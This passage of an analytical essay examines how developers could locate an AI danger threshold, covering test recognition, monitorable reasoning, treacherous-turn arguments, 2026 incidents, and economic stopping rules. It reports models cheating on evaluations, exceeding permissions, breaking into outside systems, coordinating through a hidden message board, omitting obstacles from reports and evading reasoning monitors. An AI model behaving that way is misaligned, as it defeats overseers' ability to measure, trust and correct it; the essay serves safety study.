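The rise in the recognition rate matters more than its current level of 20.6%, which need not make a set of tests useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, developers will see it misbehave in 4.9% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they will still see it misbehave in 4.0%. But if it recognises 95%, they will see it misbehave in only 0.25% and may think it has become twenty times safer.

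This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. But a test that gives the model an unguarded chance to escape is probably easier to recognise than one that has the model correct a spreadsheet. A model that recognised only a fifth of its tests might recognise nearly all of those relevant to loss of control.

Researchers can often detect evaluation awareness because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning monitorable when people or other models can read it for signs that a model has noticed a test or intends to mislead someone. Developers can use it to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that has decided not to, but only as long as the text reflects the considerations that determine what the model does.

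OpenAI has stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Reasoning can be hard to follow for innocent reasons, as an expert's notes often are, so this doesn't show that Astra is concealing anything. But it does make other evidence harder to interpret. Suppose monitors could spot every case in which one model recognised a test, but only half the cases in a later model. If the true rate doubled from 20% to 40%, developers would still measure 20%.

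Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, expected AI to become easier to understand. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he predicted that more powerful systems would learn concepts like the ones people use, and that researchers would be able to find these concepts inside the network. He imagined an artificial neuron that fired when one person in a dialogue was trying to deceive another.

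Shah was talking about the inner workings of networks, so Astra's reasoning doesn't refute him. Karnofsky also thinks it would be quite a bit harder for an AI to arrange its "digital brain" misleadingly than to behave deceptively. If Shah and Karnofsky are right, researchers may be able to replace the information they lose as written reasoning becomes less informative. They would need to do this while they can still read the reasoning, because comparing a new method with it is the easiest way to check that method.

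### Whether clumsy deception would come first

The main reply to Bostrom is that deceiving people is a skill, and that AI systems are likely to attempt it before they are good at it. Shah told AI Impacts that he expected less severe AI failures to occur before one that caused extinction. He thought that almost any route to extinction would involve deception, since people would otherwise notice the problem and turn the system off. But he would be very surprised if nobody had already discovered such deception in a less serious case.

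The argument is strong because a long series of deceptions would all have to succeed. Suppose five generations of models try to deceive their developers, who have a 90% chance of catching the first, 70% the second, and then 50%, 30% and 10%. The chance that all five escape notice is about 1%. The last generation is very hard to catch, but by then the developers have almost certainly caught an earlier one and know what to look for. They would also know that this kind of training can produce deceptive systems, so they would be less willing to trust the next test that finds no deception.

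Shah's prediction has held up fairly well, given the clumsy laboratory cases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the apparent scheming people have noticed in ordinary use. So the most extreme version of the treacherous turn, in which nobody sees any deception before the final one, already looks unlikely for AI as people are building it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued that pretence would be rare. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes him as writing in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them. Keeping lies consistent with one another takes effort. The entry calls the alternative a "sordid stumble", in which a badly aligned system gives itself away.

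Goertzel's argument is most convincing for systems with little capacity to spare, which are the ones people worry about least. A much more capable system could spare the capacity. The entry also points out that many tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly the same goals as a person. Training might therefore produce a system that understands human values well, as it must to be useful, without sharing them, and that understanding would give it most of what it needed to fake them.

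Shah's reply depends on people catching the early attempts and then fixing whatever caused them. He expected them to fix the causes, and pointed to the large amount of research that followed when people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. He acknowledged that others would disagree on this point in particular, and expect developers to patch the visible fault and release the system again.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes how AI systems could hide how close they are to a danger threshold. In his scenario, developers catch AI systems faking data and stealing money. They train the systems against this behaviour, and the incidents become less frequent. But the systems have learned to avoid getting caught, and to think further ahead about when people might find out. One person charts the incidents, finds that more powerful systems cause fewer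 of them, and concludes that a sufficiently large model should cause essentially none.

A chart of monthly incidents would look the same whether training had succeeded or failed. Suppose AI systems try to deceive developers 1,000 times a month, and developers catch half of those attempts. If training makes the systems more honest, so that they make only 100 attempts, the monthly count of incidents falls from 500 to 50. It also falls to 50 if the systems still make 1,000 attempts but developers now catch only one in twenty. To tell the difference, developers need to know what share of attempts they catch, which they can't work out from the count.

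Training could also remove the recognisable signs of deception without removing the tendency. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares imagines an AI trained to have internal mechanisms that detect and shut down the beginnings of deceptive thinking. While working on a difficult biology problem, the AI still moves towards deceiving people through trial and error. A developer who had tested it for the familiar signs would have concluded that the training had worked.

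Caught attempts at deception are evidence, but developers have reason to be careful about how they use them. An attempt is most informative before anyone trains against it. If developers use every sign of deception for training, they will have no independent way to check whether the training worked. Keeping some tests out of training would help, although a capable system might still recognise them.

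The early attempts might also never occur. In the example with five generations, the first three might have no goals worth hiding, or not realise that hiding them would be useful. If only the last two try to deceive anyone, the chance that every attempt escapes notice is 63%, up from 1% when all five try. The argument that early deception would be clumsy enough to notice therefore requires systems to start trying while they are still bad at it. Children do this because they learn to lie by practising, but a model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about deception, and might be fairly good at it by the time it had a reason to try.

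The clumsy stage could also be too short for developers to notice. If it lasts for five units of the scale and they test a new model every ten units, they have only a 50% chance of testing a model at that stage. So the reply is much stronger if models get better at deceiving people gradually, or if developers also test during training.

Even a system that knows it is a poor deceiver may have reason to try. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance two generations later. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that its goals will survive until then, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance of success, so acting now is better. If it puts the chance of survival at 50%, waiting gives it a 45% chance and is the better choice. Developers who often replace or retrain their models may therefore provoke early attempts, which they are most likely to catch. Bostrom's system, which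 expects its successors to share its goals, has no such reason to hurry.

People would also have to recognise an early attempt at deception. When one of his interviewers asked whether developers might miss some of the ways a system was going wrong, Shah considered the possibility that they would mistake an attempt to deceive them for an ordinary malfunction in unfamiliar conditions. He thought it would be strange if a system deliberately hid information and nobody investigated why, but he had no particular argument that it couldn't happen. Investigators would also need to find out why the system did what it did, which is harder if its reasoning is difficult to follow.

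Karnofsky mentions random audits as a possible remedy, in which people put extra effort into checking a sample of what a system does. These suit the small, frequent deceptions that the reply to Bostrom predicts. If auditors check 5% of a system's actions and recognise every deception they check, they have a 99% chance of catching at least one of a hundred deceptive acts. They have only a 5% chance of catching a system that behaves honestly until it is strong enough and then deceives once.

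## What developers' tests and real incidents have revealed

In 2026, AI models reached danger levels that their developers had defined in advance, and some broke into computer systems without permission. These events show how much people noticed as the models became more capable, and how long it took them. They can't show where the danger threshold lies, because people stopped the agents in the best-documented cases.

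### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI sets its danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. For cybersecurity, the framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

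In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model it was releasing, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also put GPT-5.6 Sol at High. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI had some warning, since it recognised the Critical level before releasing the model, but Astra already had the ability by then. The tests that revealed it ran in the few days before 7 August, only four weeks after the company had published its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Critical level had been the danger threshold, OpenAI would have detected it only after Astra had crossed it.

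As a model's abilities grow, it is hard to avoid a stage where developers "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability but haven't seen it either. Developers often can't safely test the dangerous act itself, so they test something easier. If a model fails the easier task, they can conclude that it couldn't manage the dangerous one. Once it passes, they can no longer conclude that, although they still haven't seen it do anything dangerous. Suppose models pass the easier test from level 55 on the scale, but experts can demonstrate the dangerous ability only from level 70. Between those levels, developers can neither rule out the danger nor demonstrate it. If each new model is ten units ahead of the last, at least one will land in that range.

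OpenAI took another 25 days to settle the question for Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack software through known flaws. But a perfect score sets only a minimum for an ability, and OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The width of the zone therefore depends partly on how much effort developers put into testing.

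OpenAI has also treated a model as having reached a level while the model was still in this zone. In 2025, according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas, it took precautions against biological risks without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is the cautious choice, but it makes the "High" label harder to interpret, because the label can mean either that experts have seen the ability or that the company has run out of tests that the model fails.

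Anthropic was more definite about Claude Opus 5.5, judging that it had reached CB-1, the lower of the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. Saying that a model hasn't reached a level is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can rule it out. It requires a test that the model still fails, and confidence that it isn't failing on purpose.

The levels for AI research are harder to apply. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI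 self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, puts that threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's range includes values above and below a doubling, so here too the evidence doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

The same post criticises OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which requires progress five times as fast as before, sustained for several months. It calculates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the level took effect. It also objects that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached that level. This matters more now than it did in July, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High for self-improvement. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High.

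Developers choose these levels, which describe what a model can do rather than whether people can stop it, so none of them is the danger threshold. Trouble can start below the Critical level. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an internal research model of comparable size broke into Hugging Face. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved.

### When models outgrow the tests

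METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to reliably tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

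GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. It cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate of Sol's horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
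|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | too long for these tasks to measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview.

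The cheating spoiled the measurement, but it was also evidence. METR published its results on 26 June. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, largely to find the answers to a test. METR had seen the same behaviour on a smaller scale. But no one could tell from its figures how far agents would go to cheat if they had the chance, and a reader who looked only at the time horizon would have found an inconclusive number.

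METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

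Measurement problems like Sol's would make it hard to use the time horizon as a stopping rule. The forum post that criticises OpenAI's red line proposes that developers halt when the horizon reaches two months, or about 350 working hours. Sol would have been 3% of the way there if METR counted its cheating as failure and at least 77% if METR counted it as success. On the November figures, models' time horizons would grow from 40 hours to 350 in about eleven months. That would give developers useful warning if the trend held and cheating didn't distort the measurement again.

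In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that time horizons overstate what AI can do in practice. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. He adds that the horizon for OpenAI's own work, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than people had predicted by extending METR's trend. This is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict when AI will become dangerous.

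It is less reassuring about control, because a system can cause harm without having good judgement. In July, many of OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the test would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

### What happened, and when people noticed

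The dates of the incidents show how long people took to notice what the systems were doing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents start using an improvised message board | 12 May | Late May, but only one team | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
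| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates for the first two incidents. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but on 12 May one left a note in a shared service asking whether others had found a missing file. The service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, an agent had also reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May, about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening.

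Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more warnings in between. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. The people in charge of the July response had not known about the earlier one or grasped what the messages meant.

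So OpenAI had a precursor signal and missed its significance. Its staff treated the events as computer faults to fix rather than as evidence of what the agents were inclined to do. They were also late to learn that the agents had attacked a target outside the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had by then told the public about the intrusion, which OpenAI had not recognised as the work of its own agents.

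According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, not why the early warnings failed. The account of what staff saw in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed those warnings.

METR's investigators counted about 700 agents in the breach. The agents divided up the work and shared what they found, which let them do more than any one of them could have done alone. Tests of a single model had not revealed this, and an estimate of danger based on what one model can do may therefore be too low for a group.

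The group also changed how its members behaved. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded its restraint and ended there. (Other agents refused to take part at all.)

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Ordinary scores would have shown only that the models failed, not that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible or that some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

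OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards, partly to see what the models could do. It later found that the setup it uses for customers could reduce attempts to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold, and concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Because the danger threshold depends on safeguards, the evaluation brought the agents closer to it than ordinary use would have. Developers who remove safeguards to measure an ability may therefore be taking a step that they wanted the measurement to help them decide on.

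Anthropic's cases differed from OpenAI's. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that on 30 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations. According to the Anadolu Agency, the evaluations dated back to April. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that, in some of the 2026 incidents, configuration errors left a route to the internet open while the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Such cases are weaker evidence that a model will ignore its limits, because its instructions described the wrong limits. They do show that testers can be mistaken about whether a test is contained, and that there is a further danger in models believing they are being tested.

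In August, the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions in its evaluations too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) reports that one agent created fake online identities to try to access secure systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, says that agents in a study by the institute acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Unlike most incident reports, this one also gives the number of runs without such actions.

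California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. No court has tested California's account. If it is right, OpenAI had largely fixed its delay in detecting incidents by September but was still slow to act on them.

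The complaint also suggests that the public learns of only some incidents. It says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. ("Lost control" has a much weaker meaning here than in the usual definition of loss of control, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.) Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts differ so much that they must cover different things, so a rise from one to another is no evidence of how close the threshold is.

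People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for AI incidents. In November, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic control, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

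### Pauses and a model held back

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to change its practices. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as it takes to run the monitored models.

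OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. It gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. When Astra launched, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

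This is what learning from a near miss should look like, but the zeros are hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained Astra with special attention to staying within its permissions, so the result may reflect a real change in the model. The model may also have recognised this kind of test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated.

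The improvement didn't carry over reliably to the next version. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what it had done. Around the same time, after the incident of 20 September, it paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

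OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which strayed from its instructions, is the clearest case in which a test stopped a release. Nobody outside the company had to be harmed first, and OpenAI gave up nearly two months of sales. The behaviour of the model it released instead, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in some ways harder to check. According to OpenAI's own assessment, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and was better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

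### What a near miss can reveal

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". On a hopeful reading, the events of 2026 fit the predictions of people who expect a gradual approach to the threshold, because failures came while people could still stop them and developers changed their conduct in response. A manager at a security company argues in TechRadar that finding such weaknesses during evaluations gives organisations time to fix them before criminals use similar methods.

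Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations study its internal systems, including unfinished models and training data. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in 2025 that such warnings would help less than people hoped. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to their book, they reason that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so warnings must come from weaker systems. They write that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that people can always find a reason why warnings from weaker systems don't count. After a disaster caused by someone misusing AI, for instance, companies might conclude that they should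 hurry to build a better AI for defence.

Yudkowsky and Soares were partly right about people explaining warnings away. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue. After the breach, OpenAI emphasised that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation (Fortune, 2026). That seems to be true, but it is not very comforting, because people may be equally unable to stop a system that is only trying to finish its task. However, OpenAI's pauses were clearly more than the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares said had met earlier warnings.

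Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger argument is that AI developers can't learn from a failure the way NASA did after fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody understands the inside of a model that well. Instead of tracing the cause, developers retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

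OpenAI's investigation explained more than this suggests, though less than NASA's did. It found that models had become more likely to probe their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. But the company could say only that this "may have contributed" to the breach, and it warned that future incidents might not resemble this one. The incident of 20 September happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences.

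Even a warning that everyone takes seriously may not reveal where the threshold is. A near miss helps to locate a threshold only if near misses become more likely close to it. Suppose developers have reached 60 safely, so there is a 25% chance that the threshold lies within the next ten units. What they should conclude from a year with a near miss, or from a year without one, depends on how common near misses are at different distances:

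| Chance of a near miss in a year if the threshold is within ten units | Chance if it is further away | Chance that it is within ten units, after a near miss | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

In the first row, the hopeful case, near misses work like the alarm in the earlier examples. In the second, near misses are equally common at any distance from the threshold, so developers can learn from them about faults in their safeguards but not about how close the threshold is. In the third, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, more capable systems stop making clumsy attempts, so a near miss is mildly reassuring and a year without any is a bad sign.

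The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour any of the rows. Sol cheated more than earlier public models that METR had tested in the same way, which fits the first row. But Astra was more capable than Sol and did much better in OpenAI's tests of whether it would exceed its permissions. If that result is genuine, near misses depend heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. If Astra recognised that it was being tested, the result fits the third row better.

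Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, looked for a measure for which the first row would be true. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so that a model needs all three to get a high result. They compared this result with how often, in 400 simulated cases, each model achieved a harmful aim without a monitor noticing. The correlation was 0.84 across models, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.57 across individual models and scenarios.

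Capability alone didn't explain the failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often. This suggests that a count of warning signs could be a better guide than a capability score. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation across models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues had to use simulated failures because nobody can safely observe real ones. They showed that their score helps rank models by risk in these simulations, but they didn't show what score a model would have at the danger threshold.

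A near miss is also evidence only about where the threshold lies under the safeguards in place at the time. Suppose the threshold is at 65 with the safeguards of OpenAI's July evaluation and at 80 with those it uses for customers. Developers who have a near miss at 60 may correctly conclude that they are close to the first threshold, but they would be wrong to assume that they are equally close to the second. If they then improve the safeguards for their evaluations, the first threshold moves, and the near miss is no longer evidence of where it is.

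In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded from the breach that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. At the pace reported in METR's November update, time horizons would grow three- to tenfold in that time. But nobody has measured how long a horizon such an attack would need, so the breach supports his view of what agents are willing to do more than his timeline.

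The incidents give firmer information about how quickly people react. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI noticed something was wrong six days after they had finished. With its safeguards that July, OpenAI would have been too late to prevent any irreversible harm that agents could do in a week. By September, if California's account is right, the delay was down to about two hours. Developers can measure this delay without knowing where the threshold is, and compare it with how much their agents can do before anyone stops them.

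## How far to advance when the threshold is unknown

Developers have to decide how far to advance even though none of the tests and incidents of 2026 located the danger threshold. Each increase in capability brings some benefit but may also cross the threshold. Economists have worked out when to stop in problems like this, and the answer depends heavily on how bad crossing would be and whether people could undo it.

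### When to stop

Suppose that a crossing shows at once and is final. Another unit of advance is then worthwhile as long as

benefit of one more unit > hazard rate × loss from crossing

Suppose each unit of capability brings a benefit of 1 and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 40. Under the uniform prior, the hazard rate at level x is 1/(100 − x). The expected loss from the next unit is 40 times that rate, which is 0.4 at the start and 0.8 at level 50. At level 60 it reaches 1, which equals the benefit, so developers should stop there.

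Developers who adopt this plan at 0 accept a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. That is reckless unless losing control of AI is no worse than giving up 40 units of progress. If the loss is 90, they should stop at 10, and if it is 100 or more, they should not start. If crossing causes a loss of 40 and also destroys all the benefits gained so far, the total loss grows with every step, and developers should stop at 30.

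The three priors from the earlier example lead to very different plans:

| Prior | If crossing costs 40 | If crossing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 100 | Stop at 60 | Stop at 40 |
| Exponential, mean 50 | Never stop | Never start |
| Heavy-tailed, 50/(50 + x) | Never stop | Never stop |

Under the exponential prior, every unit carries the same 2% risk. If the loss is below 50, every unit is worth taking, and if it is above 50, none is. Two people who share this prior but disagree slightly about the loss can therefore end up with opposite policies.

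The bottom right entry is odd, because with a loss of 60 the first unit brings an expected loss of 1.2 and a benefit of only 1. But under the heavy-tailed prior the hazard rate falls as developers advance, so a plan to go further than about 23 units has a positive expected value. Developers who looked only one unit ahead would never start, even though looking further ahead would lead them to advance without stopping. Comparing one unit's benefit with its risk is reliable only if the hazard rate never falls, which most of the economic models assume.

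As in Tsur and Zemel's models, surviving gives developers no reason to revise their plan, which already assumed that they would get that far.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, apply similar reasoning to global warming. The threshold is a temperature, crossing it permanently changes how the climate behaves, and policymakers learn only that the temperatures already reached are safe. Lemoine and Traeger calculate the loss from crossing, rather than fixing it in advance, by comparing how well people could do before and after the change under the best policy in each case.

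The possibility of tipping then adds two reasons to burn less carbon. First, more carbon raises the chance of crossing the threshold and suffering the resulting loss, which the stopping rule above already includes. Second, extra carbon may do more harm in a world that has already tipped. The second reason could also apply to AI, since a more capable system might do more damage once people had lost control of it.

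In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, accounting for possible tipping points raises the best carbon tax by up to 45% in the near term and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The published version, *Watch your step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time. The best policy is noticeably more cautious but still lets warming continue. A planner who expected a far larger loss would want to stop warming much sooner.

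Lemoine and Traeger also consider policymakers who dislike a risk more when they are unsure of its probability. In general, this aversion can make policy less cautious as well as more. In the climate simulations it raised the tax slightly. It could matter more for AI, where people don't even agree on the shape of the prior.

### What a warning is worth

Unlike survival, a precursor signal can change the plan. At 60, a ten-unit step has a 25% chance of crossing the threshold, so its expected loss is 10. Its benefit is 10 if developers don't cross the threshold, but averages 8.75 because the benefits stop if they cross partway. The step roughly breaks even, as expected at the stopping point.

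Suppose the developers have the alarm from the earlier example. If it stays silent, the chance of crossing drops to 7% and the expected loss to less than 3, so they should take the step. If it sounds, the chance rises to 73% and the expected loss to 29, so they should stay where they are. The alarm is silent about 73% of the time, and the step is then worth about 7 units after subtracting the expected loss. One use of the test is therefore worth about 5 units to developers who would otherwise have stopped at 60.

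If concealment cuts the alarm's hit rate from 80% to 20%, the test becomes worthless to the developers. Even if the alarm doesn't sound, the step has a 23% chance of crossing the threshold. Its expected loss is then 9.1, which exceeds its average benefit of 8.9, so the developers should stay at 60 whatever the result. The test still provides a little information about the threshold, but not enough to change their decision.

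A larger loss requires a much more sensitive test. Suppose crossing the threshold means a loss of 1,000. A ten-unit step is then worth taking only if its chance of crossing is below about 1%, but that chance is still 7% when the original alarm stays silent. With the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to catch about 97% of nearby thresholds to justify the step at 60, and about 92% to justify the first step from 0. To be 95% confident that a test was good enough at 60, its designers would need to have tried it on about 110 known crossings without a miss, and nobody has even one known crossing to try it on.

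### Crossings that people can undo

People could collect such a record if they could survive crossing the threshold. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant that causes damage above a fixed but unknown level. A manager who exceeds that level can repair the damage at some cost, and will know more about the threshold when deciding how much pollution to allow next.

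Suppose developers at level 60 could look for the danger threshold, which is at 73, by trying higher levels and going back whenever they cross it. They try 80 and cross it, then 70, which is safe, then 75, where they cross it again, and then 72.5, which is safe. After four attempts they know that the threshold lies between 72.5 and 75, and they have crossed it twice.

Developers who search this way, halving the range each time, gain about 19 units of capability and cross the threshold twice, on average. The search is worthwhile if undoing each crossing sets them back less than about 9 units. Groeneveld and colleagues likewise found that the best series of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops experimenting.

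They also found that managers who care more about the future should experiment more, since the knowledge improves later decisions. Higher repair costs don't always reduce experimentation. A likely reason is that they define experimentation as the activity a manager adds in order to learn. If repairs are nearly free, the manager would pollute heavily anyway and has little to add, and if repairs are ruinously expensive, experimenting costs too much.

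If the first crossing is final, developers who cross the threshold at 80 learn that it was between 60 and 80, but they have no later decisions to apply this to.

Some failures of AI control are clearly reversible. OpenAI halted the agents that broke into Hugging Face and then changed its safeguards. But developers can't just decide to run only reversible experiments. An experiment is reversible if people can still stop the system when it goes wrong, and that depends on where the danger threshold lies. To know that an experiment at 70 is reversible, developers would already need good evidence that the threshold isn't below 70.

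Even when experimenting is safe, it may be little better than watching carefully. Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, simulate a lake that begins to recycle its own phosphorus pollution once the concentration passes a critical level, which is either 0.2 or 0.7. A passive manager ignores the value of future information when choosing how much pollution to allow, but still learns from later readings. An active manager adjusts the pollution partly to learn.

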